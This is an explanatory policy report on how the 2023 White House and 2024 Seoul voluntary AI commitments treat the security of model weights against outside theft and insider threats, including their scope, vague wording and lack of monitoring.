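# What the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul AI Commitments Promised on Model Security

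## The two sets of promises and what they say about security

The White House and Seoul commitments are two sets of voluntary promises that AI companies made to governments. Seven American companies agreed to the White House commitments on 21 July 2023, under President Biden. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Most of the promises concern other matters, such as testing models before release and helping users recognise AI-generated images. But both sets include a promise to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work, from outside attackers and from people inside the company.

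### Weights, theft and insiders

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers and a much shorter program for using them. During training, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, and software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. The final numbers are the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 take up terabytes of storage. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such weights from scratch would require the computing power, data and technical know-how that went into them, none of which is needed to copy the file.

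Customers of a commercial model usually send requests to the developer's servers and never get the weights themselves. The developer can therefore block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this when a thief runs a stolen copy on other machines. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can erode that tendency with further training. RAND judged that to abuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring", a thief who had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

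The developer also cannot recover a model once copies have spread. RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked beyond recovery by early 2024, and of a second that arguably belonged in the same class. One of Meta's language models leaked online in March 2023, four months before Meta signed the White House commitments. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked, and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments that May.

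Weights are only one thing a spy might want from an AI company, and they are comparatively easy to guard. They form a large file that a company can keep on a few secured servers, and most people who use the model in their work don't need to read the whole file. Research methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes how this knowledge is scattered across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. Neither text includes a comparable promise by the companies to secure their research methods or training data.

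An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or exposes the weights, whether by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribing or extorting an employee and getting a chosen candidate hired. It also includes finding a less secure extra copy of sensitive data, which a careless employee might leave behind. The 32 experts RAND interviewed differed considerably over how feasible bribery, extortion and similar methods are for different attackers, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it.

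### From the White House to Seoul

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the companies promised anything in public, they asked for another meeting, and the White House held one on cybersecurity threats and best practices. The White House fact sheet of 21 July 2023 mentions both meetings. It is available as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in an online collection of AI policy documents.

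American officials were concerned about theft by foreign states. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023), a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed leading AI developers on cybersecurity.

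The seven companies of July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described this second round as "an important bridge to government action", at a time when an executive order on AI was in preparation. The eight signed a slightly different document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It adds a line on which models the commitments cover and a sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in AI development. The sentence on roles was sensible for a group that included the chip designer Nvidia and software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce. The wording of the commitment on weight security did not change.

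Apple became the sixteenth signatory of the White House commitments on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The Seoul commitments also had sixteen signatories by then, but not the same sixteen.

The Seoul summit followed a first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain and South Korea had both been among the twenty countries that the Biden administration consulted about the White House commitments. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes the Seoul promises as building on the Bletchley agreements and on earlier texts, including the White House commitments. The main new promise was that each company would publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks from its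 most capable models, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025.

Four more companies joined three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. That brought the total to twenty, the number that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also gives. The UK government's official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later change to the list as of June 2026.

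| Date | Commitments | Companies that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
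| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies signed both texts, including all seven original White House signatories. Ten others, including xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese developers, signed only the Seoul text. Apple, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability signed only the White House text. The White House signatories accepted much more detailed security commitments than the Seoul text contains.

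Both sets are separate from the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan on internal controls and independent audits that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Duball described the plan that month in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The third White House commitment

The full July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight numbered commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The two under security are the third, which covers model weights, and the fourth, in which the companies promise bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses in their AI systems.

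The third commitment is headed "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The three-sentence paragraph under this heading contains four distinct promises.

The companies first agree to treat the unreleased weights of covered models "as core intellectual property for their business", especially with regard to cybersecurity and insider risks. This puts weights in the same category as chip designs or the source code of a flagship product, which companies already know how to handle.

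The companies also commit to "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", which security specialists usually call the principle of least privilege. An engineer who keeps a training run going may need to handle the weights, but a colleague in marketing does not and, under this clause, should have no way to reach them.

The same sentence also commits each company to setting up "a robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could take the weights, and a detection program monitors those who still have access, for instance by flagging an employee who copies unusual amounts of data.

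In the last commitment, the companies agree to use "an appropriately secure environment" both for storing the weights and for working with them. The aim is to make an "unsanctioned release" less likely. The words "working with" extend the clause beyond storage, because a developer must load the weights onto many machines whenever it trains, tests or runs a model.

The phrase "This includes" introduces limited access and insider threat detection, which makes them parts of treating weights as core intellectual property. A slightly different phrase, "In addition, it requires", introduces the secure environment.

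The White House fact sheet of the same day is less specific and omits all four undertakings. It repeats the heading, calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system", and adds that the companies consider it vital to release weights only when they intend to and after considering the security risks. The third commitment itself does not include that last statement. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the announcement gave no details on how a company should decide whether to publish a model's weights. Meta already disagreed with most of the other signatories on this question.

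### The two mentions in the Seoul text

The Seoul signatories address weight security twice, in different parts of the document and for different purposes. The first mention is near the top of AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, where the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and then list eight. The third is to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for model weights that are "proprietary and unreleased", a phrase that also appears in the White House heading.

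The eight items on the Seoul list follow the eight White House headings in the same order, with small changes of wording, but the list leaves out the explanatory paragraphs beneath those headings. Companies that signed only at Seoul, such as xAI and Mistral, therefore promised to invest in safeguards against insiders, but did not agree in these texts to restrict access by job function, run a detection program or keep weights in a secure environment.

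The second mention is in the new part of the document, eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies are to do about severe risks. In paragraph II they agree to set risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. In paragraph III they agree to explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, through measures "such as modifying system behaviours and implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". In paragraph IV they agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if no measures can keep the risk below the threshold.

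Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments states a purpose for securing model weights that the White House text leaves mostly implicit. The White House signatories promised to protect weights as valuable property. The companies at Seoul also treated security controls as a way to limit the risks of a dangerous model, on a par with changes to how the model behaves. Pairing the two makes sense because someone who steals the weights could undo a change that stops the model from helping with weapons.

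Paragraph III does not mention insiders, though its phrase "robust security controls" could easily cover them. The word "insider" appears only in the opening list of best practices, which is outside the numbered paragraphs. The companies' promise of public transparency in paragraph VII refers to paragraphs I to VI, not to that list.

### Voluntary promises without a monitor

Neither text is legally binding in itself. The White House document calls its contents voluntary commitments, and in it the Biden administration described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", which would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation took over. The Seoul signatories also acted "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed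 the Seoul agreement in the British government's press release but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. A year earlier, Ee and O'Brien had found it unclear how much force the White House promises would have without new legislation.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) identifies a key flaw in the design of the White House commitments: the government created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. The British and South Korean governments did not set up a monitoring body in the Seoul text either. They left the companies to report on themselves, to share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether the companies follow their own frameworks.

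## Which models and which weights the promises covered

### Three definitions of a covered model

The third White House commitment covers only some of the weights that a company keeps to itself. It applies to "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope", and the July 2023 text limits that scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives the example of models more powerful than all those already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

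The five named models marked the frontier, and the promise covered only models more powerful than those. The weights of GPT-4 and the other four were therefore outside the promise on the day the companies made it, and storing them carelessly would not have broken the letter of the third commitment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* both described the commitments as applying only to future models. But the clause was easy to misread, and the legal blog e-Discovery Team (2023) took the named models themselves to be covered.

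The text contains no test or score for deciding when one model is "overall more powerful" than another. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the commitments did not apply to models that equalled GPT-4 or fell short of it, and that they seemed to exclude specialised systems without its breadth. His comments appear in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of expert notes on the announcement.

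The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different scope clause, which covered models more powerful overall than the company's own "current most advanced model". This suited the new group better, since a company such as Salesforce might never have built anything that beat GPT-4. It also covered some weak models, though the preamble lets each company set its priorities according to what its systems can do. It is unclear whether the new clause also applied to the original seven companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* describes the White House as having modified the scope, but the September document does not mention the earlier signatories.

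The Seoul commitments of May 2024 cover only "frontier AI", defined in AGORA's copy of the text as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only matches the most advanced ones is therefore covered by the Seoul commitments but not by the July 2023 White House clause. The term "general-purpose" probably excludes image generators, which the July text compares with DALL-E 2.

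### A fixed frontier or a moving one

The "current" frontier in the July text could mean the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier whenever someone applies the clause. The list of named models supports the first reading, as does the ordinary meaning of "currently" in a dated document. But a frontier normally moves, and the companies meant the promises to last until regulation replaced them, which supports the second. A line fixed at GPT-4 would also eventually cover almost every serious new model, including many that pose no new danger, which would be odd in a text aimed at the most powerful ones.

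The choice of reading matters most for a company that trails the leader. On the fixed reading, the promises cover any model it builds that is more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. On the moving reading, they never cover its models, however capable, as long as the company stays behind the leader.

To illustrate the differences, suppose that in 2023 the best released model scores 100 on an agreed test and a trailing company's best model scores 80. A year later the leader sells access to a model that scores 130 but keeps the weights private, and both companies are training new models. The Seoul column uses the best model available at that later date.

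| Model, a year later | July text, fixed | July text, moving | September text, fixed | September text, moving | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing company's new model, scoring 95 | Out | Out | In | In | Out |
| Trailing company's new model, scoring 110 | In | Out | In | In | Out |
| Leader's new model, scoring 150 | In | In | In | In | In |
| Leader's model on sale, scoring 130 | In | Out | In | Out | In |

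The last row shows a second problem with the moving reading. Once the leader launches a model, that model is part of the frontier and cannot be more powerful than itself, so it would leave the scope of the July text on launch day. The result is even stranger under the September text, which compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. A newly finished model would become the company's most advanced, and the promise would stop protecting its weights when training ended. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this. The fixed reading is therefore more plausible for weight security, even though it makes the scope very wide by late 2026 and permanently excludes GPT-4.

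*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024. The researchers chose flagships because the September text focuses on each company's most advanced model and the July text names several flagships. This made the companies easier to compare, but it meant judging weight security partly on models such as Meta's Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could already download.

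### "Proprietary" and "unreleased"

The heading of the third White House commitment refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but the paragraph beneath it covers only "unreleased" ones. Weights are proprietary if a company owns them and controls their use, and unreleased if they have not left the company. A company can publish weights and still own them, as Meta did when it released Llama 2 under a licence. GPT-4's weights were proprietary and unpublished, although millions of people were using the model.

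It is unclear whether the third commitment covers a model that is on sale but whose weights are private, because "unreleased weights" could mean either unpublished weights or the weights of a model that hasn't launched. The scope clause gives some support to the second meaning, since it calls GPT-4 and Claude 2 "released models" even though their developers had kept the weights private. If the third commitment uses "released" in the same sense, its protection ends at launch, and only the word "proprietary" in the heading could extend it.

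The first meaning fits the commitment better because "unreleased" there describes the weights, not the model. The same paragraph ends with the aim of reducing the risk of "unsanctioned release", which must mean the weights getting out, since a company wouldn't launch a commercial service by accident. The fact sheet also refers to releasing weights. The Seoul text is clearer because it uses "deploy" for making a model available and "unreleased" only for weights.

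If "unreleased" means unpublished, omitting "proprietary" changes little, because weights that a company keeps private are unreleased whether or not it sells access to the model. The same is true of paragraph III of the Seoul text, which also omits "proprietary" although the opening list of best practices includes it.

### Five cases

Models in training are the most obvious subject of both sets of promises, but the wording fits them awkwardly. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and an early copy may be much weaker than GPT-4. Read literally, the July clause would not cover that copy until the model had improved enough. It makes more sense to judge the model by what the developer expects it to become, especially since a thief with enough computing power could continue the training. The Seoul text is more helpful because paragraph I has companies assess risks across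 a model's whole life, including during training where appropriate.

A finished model that the company has not launched is the easiest case. In spring 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If such a model is stronger than anything on the market, the July clause covers it on either reading of "current", and its weights are clearly unreleased. Only the moving reading of the September text would exclude it. On the moving reading of the July text, though, the model would lose its protection if a rival launched a stronger one first.

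Some models are available to customers through an interface while their weights stay private. Whether the White House promise covers such a model depends on the meanings of "frontier" and "unreleased". If the frontier is fixed and "unreleased" means unpublished, the promise covers every such model that is stronger than those of July 2023. If the frontier moves, or if "unreleased" means not yet launched, coverage ends on launch day. The Seoul promise covers a model only while it keeps up with the best models, even though its weights remain just as capable after it falls behind.

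Until a developer publishes a covered model's weights, they need the same protection as weights it will never publish, even if publication is planned for next month. After publication, there is nothing left to protect. Protection matters before a planned publication because the developer may still be testing the model, and it can cancel the publication but cannot take back a leak. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, argued that another leak like that of Meta's first Llama model would clearly violate the promise. This slightly overstates the promise, because the companies promised only to reduce the risk of a leak.

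Palantir, a data analytics company that signed in September 2023, is unlike the other signatories. Its documentation lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for use on its AI platform. In an interview about the US military's use of Claude, its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026) that "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", meaning large language models. The September clause compares a model with the best one that the signatory has produced. The clause is of little use for a company that has produced no comparable model, because it covers either nothing or any model at all.

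The promise to treat weights as core intellectual property "for their business" also suggests that each company had its own models in mind. The text does not clearly require a firm to guard its copy of another developer's weights, even though such a firm could be a tempting target. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* concluded that promising weight security made little sense for companies that largely do not build models, and its scoring treated Palantir as having no frontier model to protect. The promise could still matter if such a company later trained a powerful model.

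### Open release and the case for a narrow promise

These promises don't stop a company from publishing its weights on purpose. Meta announced on 18 July 2023 that it would make Llama 2 available for free, as Confino reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (2023). Three days later, Meta signed the White House commitments. The fact sheet mentions considering security risks before releasing weights, but it leaves the decision to the developer.

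Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, called that line "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". He noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model appeared online within a day of release. Fist added that many of the other safety and security promises become much less valuable if companies may publish the weights of frontier models.

When Kahn asked Meta how its promise on weights fit with releasing models openly, a spokesperson replied that wide access lets an open community keep finding and fixing weaknesses. Kahn expected Meta to say of future models that it had considered the risks before publishing them. Meta (2024) later expanded on its argument in a submission to the US government, saying that many outsiders can examine an open model, while a closed one depends on in-house experts. This is a serious argument for openness, but a flaw that outsiders find in a published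 model is harder to correct because the developer cannot update the copies that other people already have.

The US government did not close the gap. In *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press that officials saw no need for restrictions for the time being. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. By 2026, support for open release had spread well beyond Meta. Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Palantir are among the signatories on Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July of that year. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they mostly sell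 closed models, but Anthropic did not.

This history helps to explain the narrow wording. A promise never to release weights would have ruled out Meta's whole approach, so Meta would have had little reason to sign it. Concentrating on the newest models also makes sense for safety, because nobody has yet measured what they can do, and a model stolen before launch may not have all its safeguards. Fist considered frontier models an important category to regulate. He also thought it nearly impossible to get voluntary promises from everyone able to build more specialised systems, because so many more developers can build them.

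Still, models already on sale are worth stealing too. Fist pointed out that frontier models had huge commercial value. A thief gets the same capabilities whether or not customers are paying to use the model, and in July 2023 the most capable language model available to steal may well have been GPT-4, which the text excluded by name. Companies have commercial reasons to protect the models they sell even without a promise to the White House, but those reasons weaken once a newer model replaces the old one, even though the old weights are still just as dangerous if stolen.

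## How much protection the promises required

Neither set of commitments names specific controls, a test or a technical standard for weight security. The White House signatories promised four kinds of conduct, in terms such as "robust" and "appropriately secure" that each company had to interpret for itself. The Seoul signatories also promised a result, namely that severe risks would stay below a level that each company would set.

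### Core intellectual property and limited access

The promise to treat weights "as core intellectual property" is more about how much priority to give their protection than about how to protect them. Large companies commonly sort their information by sensitivity, with the strictest rules for the top class. To keep the promise, a company would put covered weights in the top class, apply that class's existing rules, make someone responsible for the weights and keep an inventory of every copy. An outsider could check the inventory and a dated classification policy that mentions weights, while a general assurance that the company values its intellectual property would prove very little.

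The promise to limit access to "those whose job function requires it" is more concrete. A company would tie permission to read the weights to particular roles and withdraw it when someone changes jobs. It would also separate using a model from copying it, since a researcher who studies a model's answers can query it through an internal interface without permission to open the weights file. To show that it kept the promise, the company would need a list of every person and automated account with read access, the reason for each, and records of regular reviews. An auditor could compare that list with the work people do, which probably makes this the easiest of the four promises to check.

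The company still decides what each job requires. If managers conclude that two thousand engineers need to handle weights, giving them all access doesn't break the promise. The clause doesn't require a second person's approval either, so an engineer with legitimate access may be able to copy the weights alone. Anthropic went further. Its 2023 security practices required more than one person to authorise access to the systems on which it develops and deploys frontier models, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

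### A different standard for each company

The insider threat program has to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The level of protection this clause requires therefore depends on how well a company already guards its other secrets, not on how dangerous the model is.

Suppose a chipmaker and a start-up train equally capable models. The chipmaker records every time someone opens a chip design file, uses software to flag unusual downloads, and has a team of investigators follow up the alerts. It must do something comparable for the model's weights, and would break its promise if it only kept logs that nobody read. The start-up keeps its most valuable secrets in a shared folder, protected only by an automatic alert when someone logs in from a new country. Extending that alert to the weights would make their protection consistent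 with that of its other secrets. The start-up could therefore satisfy this comparison with less protection than the chipmaker would need, although a thief would get an equally capable model from either company.

The start-up cannot rely on the comparison alone, because its program must also be "robust", and nobody would ordinarily call a single login alert a robust program. But the text does not define the word. American law also sets a low minimum, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that protects nothing has no trade secrets to compare with.

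If the weights are themselves the company's most valuable secret, as they may well be for a start-up that only builds models, the clause compares their protection with itself, and any level of protection satisfies it. The clause demands more of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which had valuable secrets to guard long before they had large language models.

There was a practical argument for comparing model weights to trade secrets. The White House text describes the companies as making their commitments "immediately", and a company with a working insider threat program could extend it to model weights without waiting for a new standard. Security staff could also cite the comparison when research teams wanted an exemption. Its weakness is that companies protect trade secrets according to what a theft would cost the company. If someone used a stolen model for a cyberattack or to help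 build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people.

### What an insider threat program contains

The White House text does not describe an insider threat program, but US agencies have published detailed advice on running one. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for government departments, has chapters on appointing a senior official, staffing the program, training employees, getting access to information, monitoring network activity, and analysing and responding to the results.

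The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security standards, includes an insider threat program in its catalogue of controls. Open Security Architecture's *PM-12 Insider Threat Program*, which reproduces the entry, calls for an incident team drawn from several disciplines and for technical and nontechnical information to be combined centrally. A large download at midnight may be innocent, but it is more suspicious if the employee resigned that afternoon. Network staff see the download and personnel staff know about the resignation, so neither would notice the problem alone. An executive order already requires organisations that handle classified information to run such programs, so a signatory with classified contracts may have had one before 2023.

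For model weights, a program would start with access logs, which record which person or automated account opened the weights, when, from which machine, and how much data moved. The company should store the logs where the administrators being logged cannot alter them.

Software then compares the logs with normal behaviour. It should raise an alarm when an engineer copies weights to an unfamiliar storage account, but not when the same engineer loads them onto a training cluster, as they do every day. Normal behaviour is hard to define in a research company where projects change weekly, and people start to ignore alarms when too many are false.

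Investigators decide what an alert means. If they find that a tired employee took a shortcut, the right response may be training or a better tool. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) recommends a threat management team from several disciplines, which would let the company consider legal and personnel questions before it accuses anyone.

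Offboarding is the process of ending someone's access when they leave, a time of higher risk. The company closes the person's accounts, replaces any shared passwords or keys they knew, collects their devices and reviews their recent activity. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* reports that CISA's revised guide of September 2026 includes advice on the risky period around involuntary or contentious departures.

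To show that its security program works, a company could name the official in charge and describe drills in which a trusted employee tries to remove a dummy file about the size of the model weights. The most useful result would be how long the team took to notice and stop the attempt.

Speed is crucial because detection alone does not stop a theft. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. An insider could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, so an alert that an analyst reads the next morning would come too late. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes more than eighteen days, which gives investigators time to act. Detection can't retrieve a file that has already left, but it can deter a thief who fears getting caught.

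The White House companies explicitly promised to detect insider threats, but the only preventive measures they promised were limits on access and a secure environment. They did not promise two-person approval or limits on outgoing data. The draft guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST, suggests preventive measures against insiders, such as limiting access or requiring two people to act together, and recommends protections against the removal of large amounts of data.

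### An "appropriately secure environment"

A secure environment for weights might consist of a small group of servers that store them in encrypted form, with tight limits on what software can run there, what data can leave and who can enter the building. The promise is harder to keep during training than in storage, because researchers keep changing the code that runs on the machines holding the weights. The company has to let that work continue without giving the code an easy way to send data out.

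Evidence for this promise would include the network's actual settings, an independent review and the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. A company would also need to show that it had fixed the weaknesses the specialists found. A description of the intended design is weaker evidence, because attackers look for places where the real system differs from the plan.

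The word "appropriately" makes it hard to tell how much protection the clause requires. The clause's only stated purpose is to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release, and almost any security measure does that a little. Read together with the promise about core intellectual property, the clause plausibly requires at least the security that the company gives its other important assets. Whether it requires more depends on which attackers the company has to keep out, which the clause doesn't specify.

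Other documents offer possible standards. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an approximate equivalent, or NIST's baseline for high-impact systems. The framework describes the results a security program should achieve and lets an organisation choose its methods, while the baseline is a long list of specific controls. The profile also refers to RAND's five security levels for model weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends security in proportion to the risk. The White House promise includes none of this advice, so a company could ignore all of it and still argue that its environment was appropriate.

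### The Seoul test

Under paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul commitments, a company may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that its measures, including security controls, will keep the risk below its threshold. Otherwise, it must improve them or stop. A White House signatory, by contrast, could meet its commitments by running all the programs it promised, even if they were too weak for a particularly dangerous model.

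Suppose a company estimates that theft of its new model would cause $5 billion of damage, and that its current security leaves a 10% chance of theft in a given year. The expected damage is 0.10 × $5 billion, or $500 million a year. If the company's threshold is $100 million a year, it must reduce the chance of theft to 2%, find another way to reduce the damage, or stop. Now suppose a rival has the same model and the same security but a threshold of $1 billion a year. The rival can carry on unchanged, and both companies can say they are following the Seoul commitments.

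Real thresholds seldom contain such numbers, though some researchers think they should. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring misuse by expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success, minus the harm that would have happened without AI. The method also adjusts for how people can access the model, and can rate openly available weights as more dangerous than a public service.

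The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks from stolen weights to those from open ones, so a company estimating the risk from theft can't count on its filters and account bans, and its security has to be good enough without them.

The words "develop or deploy" matter because keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't prevent someone from stealing the weights from the company's servers. If the company cannot protect dangerous weights well enough, it has to stop before creating them. For models whose safety depends on secrecy, the U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly advised developers to build them only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

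This could be very demanding if companies took it seriously. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some critical measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would probably take years. A company that needed those measures to keep risk below its threshold would have to wait while its competitors moved ahead. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls the promise not to develop or deploy a strong commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But the same pressure can affect where a company sets its threshold and how it estimates the risk.

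The Seoul signatories accepted some limits on that choice. In AGORA's copy of the text, they agree to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to give examples of intolerable situations. A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. These conditions are useful, but no government or outside expert can reject a threshold under them for being too high. If a company judges that a model would pose little risk even if stolen, the three paragraphs may require no special protection for its weights, leaving only the general promise to invest in safeguards.

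Companies' published thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk with Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds enough expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold at all.

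Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and all twelve got below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. METR, a US research group that evaluates AI models, also compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of them.

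Governments have not filled the gap. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risks as of January 2026, although agreeing on them had been a stated goal of the Seoul summit.

### The argument over flexible wording

Some flexibility was sensible because security advice changes quickly, and a detailed list from July 2023 would already look dated. In January 2026 CISA published new guidance on assembling insider threat teams, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes as relevant well beyond critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency's September revision of its main guide added material on remote work and on AI used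 to manipulate or deceive. The Seoul text refers to "current best practices", so the expected measures can improve over time.

Companies also differ in how much of their security they control. A cloud provider that owns its data centres can secure the buildings and the machines itself, while a start-up that rents computing power depends partly on its supplier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* acknowledges that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and aim for more than legal compliance, and that publishing every detail of how a company protects itself could weaken its security. Stelling and colleagues similarly accept that giving companies some discretion may be practical while the technical questions remain unsettled.

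The main criticism is that nobody can tell when a company has done enough. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), published by the law firm within days of the announcement, made part of this point. It described the promises as "often broadly worded", though it also called them the administration's most serious step yet towards regulating AI. It found the same imprecision in other commitments, such as those on testing models and labelling AI-generated content.

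*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found no "decidable criteria" in the commitments for judging whether a company's actions were sufficient, so the researchers had to write their own. Even then, two scorers working independently agreed on only 363 of 480 initial judgements across the eight commitments. The researchers named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, along with uncertainty about how the promises applied to each company. They recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

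The criticism seems right despite the case for flexibility. Changing threats are a good reason not to prescribe a particular monitoring tool, but they don't explain why the companies never agreed on what would count as proof. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute leaves developers considerable freedom over their security measures but asks them to record which measures they have put in place and what any break-in tests found. The signatories could have promised to keep similar records and show them to a trusted outsider without publishing anything useful to a thief.

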